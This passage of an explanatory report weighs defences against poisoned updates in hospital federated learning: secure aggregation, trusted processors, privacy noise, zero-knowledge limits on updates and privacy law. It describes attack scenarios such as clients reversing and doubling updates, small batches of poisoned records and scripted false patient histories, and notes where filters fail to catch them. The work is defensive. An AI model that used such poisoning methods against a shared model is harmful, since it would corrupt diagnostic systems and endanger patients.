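| From B (update 2) | 15 | 60 | 28 |
| From C (update 6) | 77 | 9 | 21 |
| Total, modulo 101 | 31 | 38 | 41 |

A's pieces add up to 203, which leaves a remainder of 1, and the other rows work in the same way. Each hospital adds up the pieces it receives and sends the total to the server. The server adds 31, 38 and 41 and gets 110, which leaves a remainder of 9, the sum of the three updates. The server would also get 9 if every update were 3, so it cannot calculate a median, a Krum score or any distance between hospitals. At least three hospitals must take part, because if there were only two, each could find the other's update by subtracting its own from the sum.

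Mitrovska and colleagues tested secure aggregation on brain scans from 618 people, divided among three or four simulated clients. Its accuracy was within 0.8 percentage points of ordinary FedAvg's in all six comparisons. They report no result for secure aggregation when the mix of diagnoses differed between clients. In one such test, ordinary FedAvg scored 64.2%, compared with 81.0% for pooled training. All the clients were honest, so the tests measure how encryption affects accuracy but not what a consortium loses by giving up its filter. ur Rehman and colleagues warn that a faulty or malicious client can stop a related encrypted method from converging, though they expect most medical participants to be trustworthy.

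A consortium can still look for faults through local test scores, which is how FeTS found Site 48, but a malicious hospital could report false scores. Comparing training runs with and without a flagged hospital can also expose that hospital's update. If both runs start from the same model and the other hospitals use the same batches, the difference between the first-round sums is exactly the flagged hospital's update.

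As a compromise, the server could see only the summed updates of small groups of hospitals and filter the group averages, as in bucketing. Each group would need at least three hospitals to hide their individual updates, so the median could tolerate one bad hospital only in a consortium of nine or more.

Small consortia may do better with a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a processor that runs an agreed program and hides the data even from the computer's owner. FeTS ran its server in one, but only to average the updates. The same hardware could run a filter and reveal to the operator only which hospital to investigate. The hospitals would have to trust the processor's manufacturer, and the filter could still flag an honest hospital.

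### How privacy noise affects a filter

Differential privacy limits what an update reveals by adding random noise. In the version that Nayak (2024) tests in *Differentially Private Federated Learning with Byzantine-Robust Aggregation*, each client shortens its update to a maximum length $C$. It then adds noise with a standard deviation of $\sigma C$ to every parameter. If the model has $d$ parameters, the noise has a typical length of

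$$\sigma C \sqrt{d}$$

Nayak uses $C = 3$ and $\sigma = 0.2$. With 25 parameters, the noise has a typical length of 3, the same as the longest permitted update. With the 10,000 or so parameters in Malkani's skin-image layer, the noise would have a typical length of 60, so the distances between hospitals would be almost entirely noise.

In Nayak's simulation, five of the 20 clients reversed and doubled their updates. A trimmed mean without noise reached 76.7% accuracy and an F1 score of 0.393 for the less common class. F1 combines the share of cases a model finds with the share of its alarms that are correct, and a perfect score is 1. With noise, accuracy fell to 65.1% and F1 to 0.119. Always predicting the more common class would have given about 70% accuracy. These results are weak evidence about hospitals because Nayak used synthetic data and tested only one kind of attack.

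The noise may also protect privacy much less than intended. Nayak's formula gives a privacy loss of about 9 (lower is better), based on the assumption that each client has a one-in-twenty chance of joining a round. But the algorithm includes every client in every round, which raises the loss to about 186 under the same formula. Stronger protection would require more noise, which would make the filter even less accurate.

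The server could avoid the problem by filtering the updates before adding noise, but then the server, or a sealed processor, would have to see the exact updates. The consortium would also need a new privacy calculation, because the filter changes how much one hospital can affect the result.

### Limiting an update without seeing it

Cryptography can enforce a limit on a hospital's update without revealing the update. The hospital first sends a commitment to each parameter, a code that conceals the number but prevents the hospital from changing it later. It then sends a zero-knowledge proof, which lets the server verify that the hidden numbers satisfy the limit without learning anything else about them.

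For example, the hospital can prove that a number lies between 0 and 255 by committing to eight binary digits, proving that each is 0 or 1, and proving that together they make up the number. A similar proof about the sum of squares limits the length of the whole update. Since the server knows the previous combined update, the hospital can also prove that its new update lies within a chosen distance of the previous one. The server then adds up only the updates with valid proofs.

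The work grows with the size of the model. At 16 binary digits per parameter, this simple method requires every hospital, in every round, to produce proofs for 160,000 digits in a 10,000-parameter layer or 160 million in a ten-million-parameter network. More advanced proofs are much smaller, but they still take longer to create for larger models. A six-hospital consortium could probably manage this for a small model, but doing it for a large imaging network would be much harder.

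Such proofs also cannot show that the hospital trained on real patients or that its update points in a useful direction, so a reversed update can pass. Someone must also choose the limit without seeing the updates, and a strict limit would force honest hospitals with long updates to shorten them. These checks are therefore better suited to using a lenient limit to catch noise and enlarged updates. Krum and the median are harder to run on hidden updates because they compare hospitals with one another.

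### Does privacy law prevent detection?

In the newspaper article *Veneno digital*, Vega Barbas, Abtahi and colleagues at the Karolinska Institute in Sweden and the Technical University of Madrid argue that privacy law can shield attackers. They write that detecting subtle sabotage would require comparing thousands of patients across health centres, which the law restricts.

The review behind the article is more cautious. In *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures*, Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues (2026) explain that US and European privacy laws both allow some processing for security and healthcare operations. They call the difficulties "substantive operational hurdles rather than insurmountable legal barriers". They think many institutions avoid large-scale searches for anomalies for fear of breaking the rules.

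The review combines 41 security studies with eight hypothetical attacks. Its estimates of detection times (over a year for the federated attack) are expert judgements, and it does not measure how much privacy law delays detection. Abtahi and colleagues list detection times among their empirical findings in one summary, but elsewhere they say that the scenarios are not documented incidents.

Abtahi and colleagues' best example of a legal obstacle is an attack in which 200 to 500 people visit clinics over 12 to 18 months and give scripted false histories. The clinics would record these visits accurately, so checks of formats and label codes would find nothing. Investigators might have to link patients across clinics to see the pattern. Abtahi and colleagues give this scenario their lowest confidence rating.

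Privacy law is less of an obstacle once a consortium has flagged a hospital, because the hospital can check its own records and test models on its own patients, then share only summaries and scores. Outside specialists can inspect the data only with a legal basis and after patients' identities have been carefully removed, but FeTS did examine a sample from Site 48. Secure aggregation and privacy noise hinder filtering more than privacy law does. Both are design choices, although a hospital's lawyers may insist on them.

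Keeping each hospital's data separate can help investigators find poisoned records. Abtahi and colleagues describe an attacker who adds 250 poisoned records at one of 50 institutions, each with 20,000 records. The poisoned records make up 0.025% of all the data but about 1.25% of that institution's. An inspector would need to draw about 12,000 records from the whole federation to have a 95% chance of including a poisoned one, but only about 240 from the affected institution. The inspector would still have to recognise the poisoned record, and the consortium would have to know which institution to inspect.

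In *Leveraging imperfection with MEDLEY*, Abtahi, Astaraki and Seoane propose comparing the predictions of varied models and asking people to investigate systematic disagreements. They present the system, MEDLEY, as a proof of concept and leave testing in clinical practice to future research. In a federation, staff would look for hospitals whose local models often disagree with the others. An atypical hospital's model might also disagree, so a disagreement would be only another flag to investigate.

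The review also recommends robust aggregation as the main defence for federated learning, despite calling it inadequate against sophisticated attacks. Abtahi and colleagues want it included in the technical rules for the European Health Data Space, a planned network of health data across the EU. The European Commission has until March 2027 to adopt those rules. If the rules required an outlier filter but no investigation of the hospitals it flagged, honest hospitals with unusual patients could lose their influence on the shared model without anyone checking their data.
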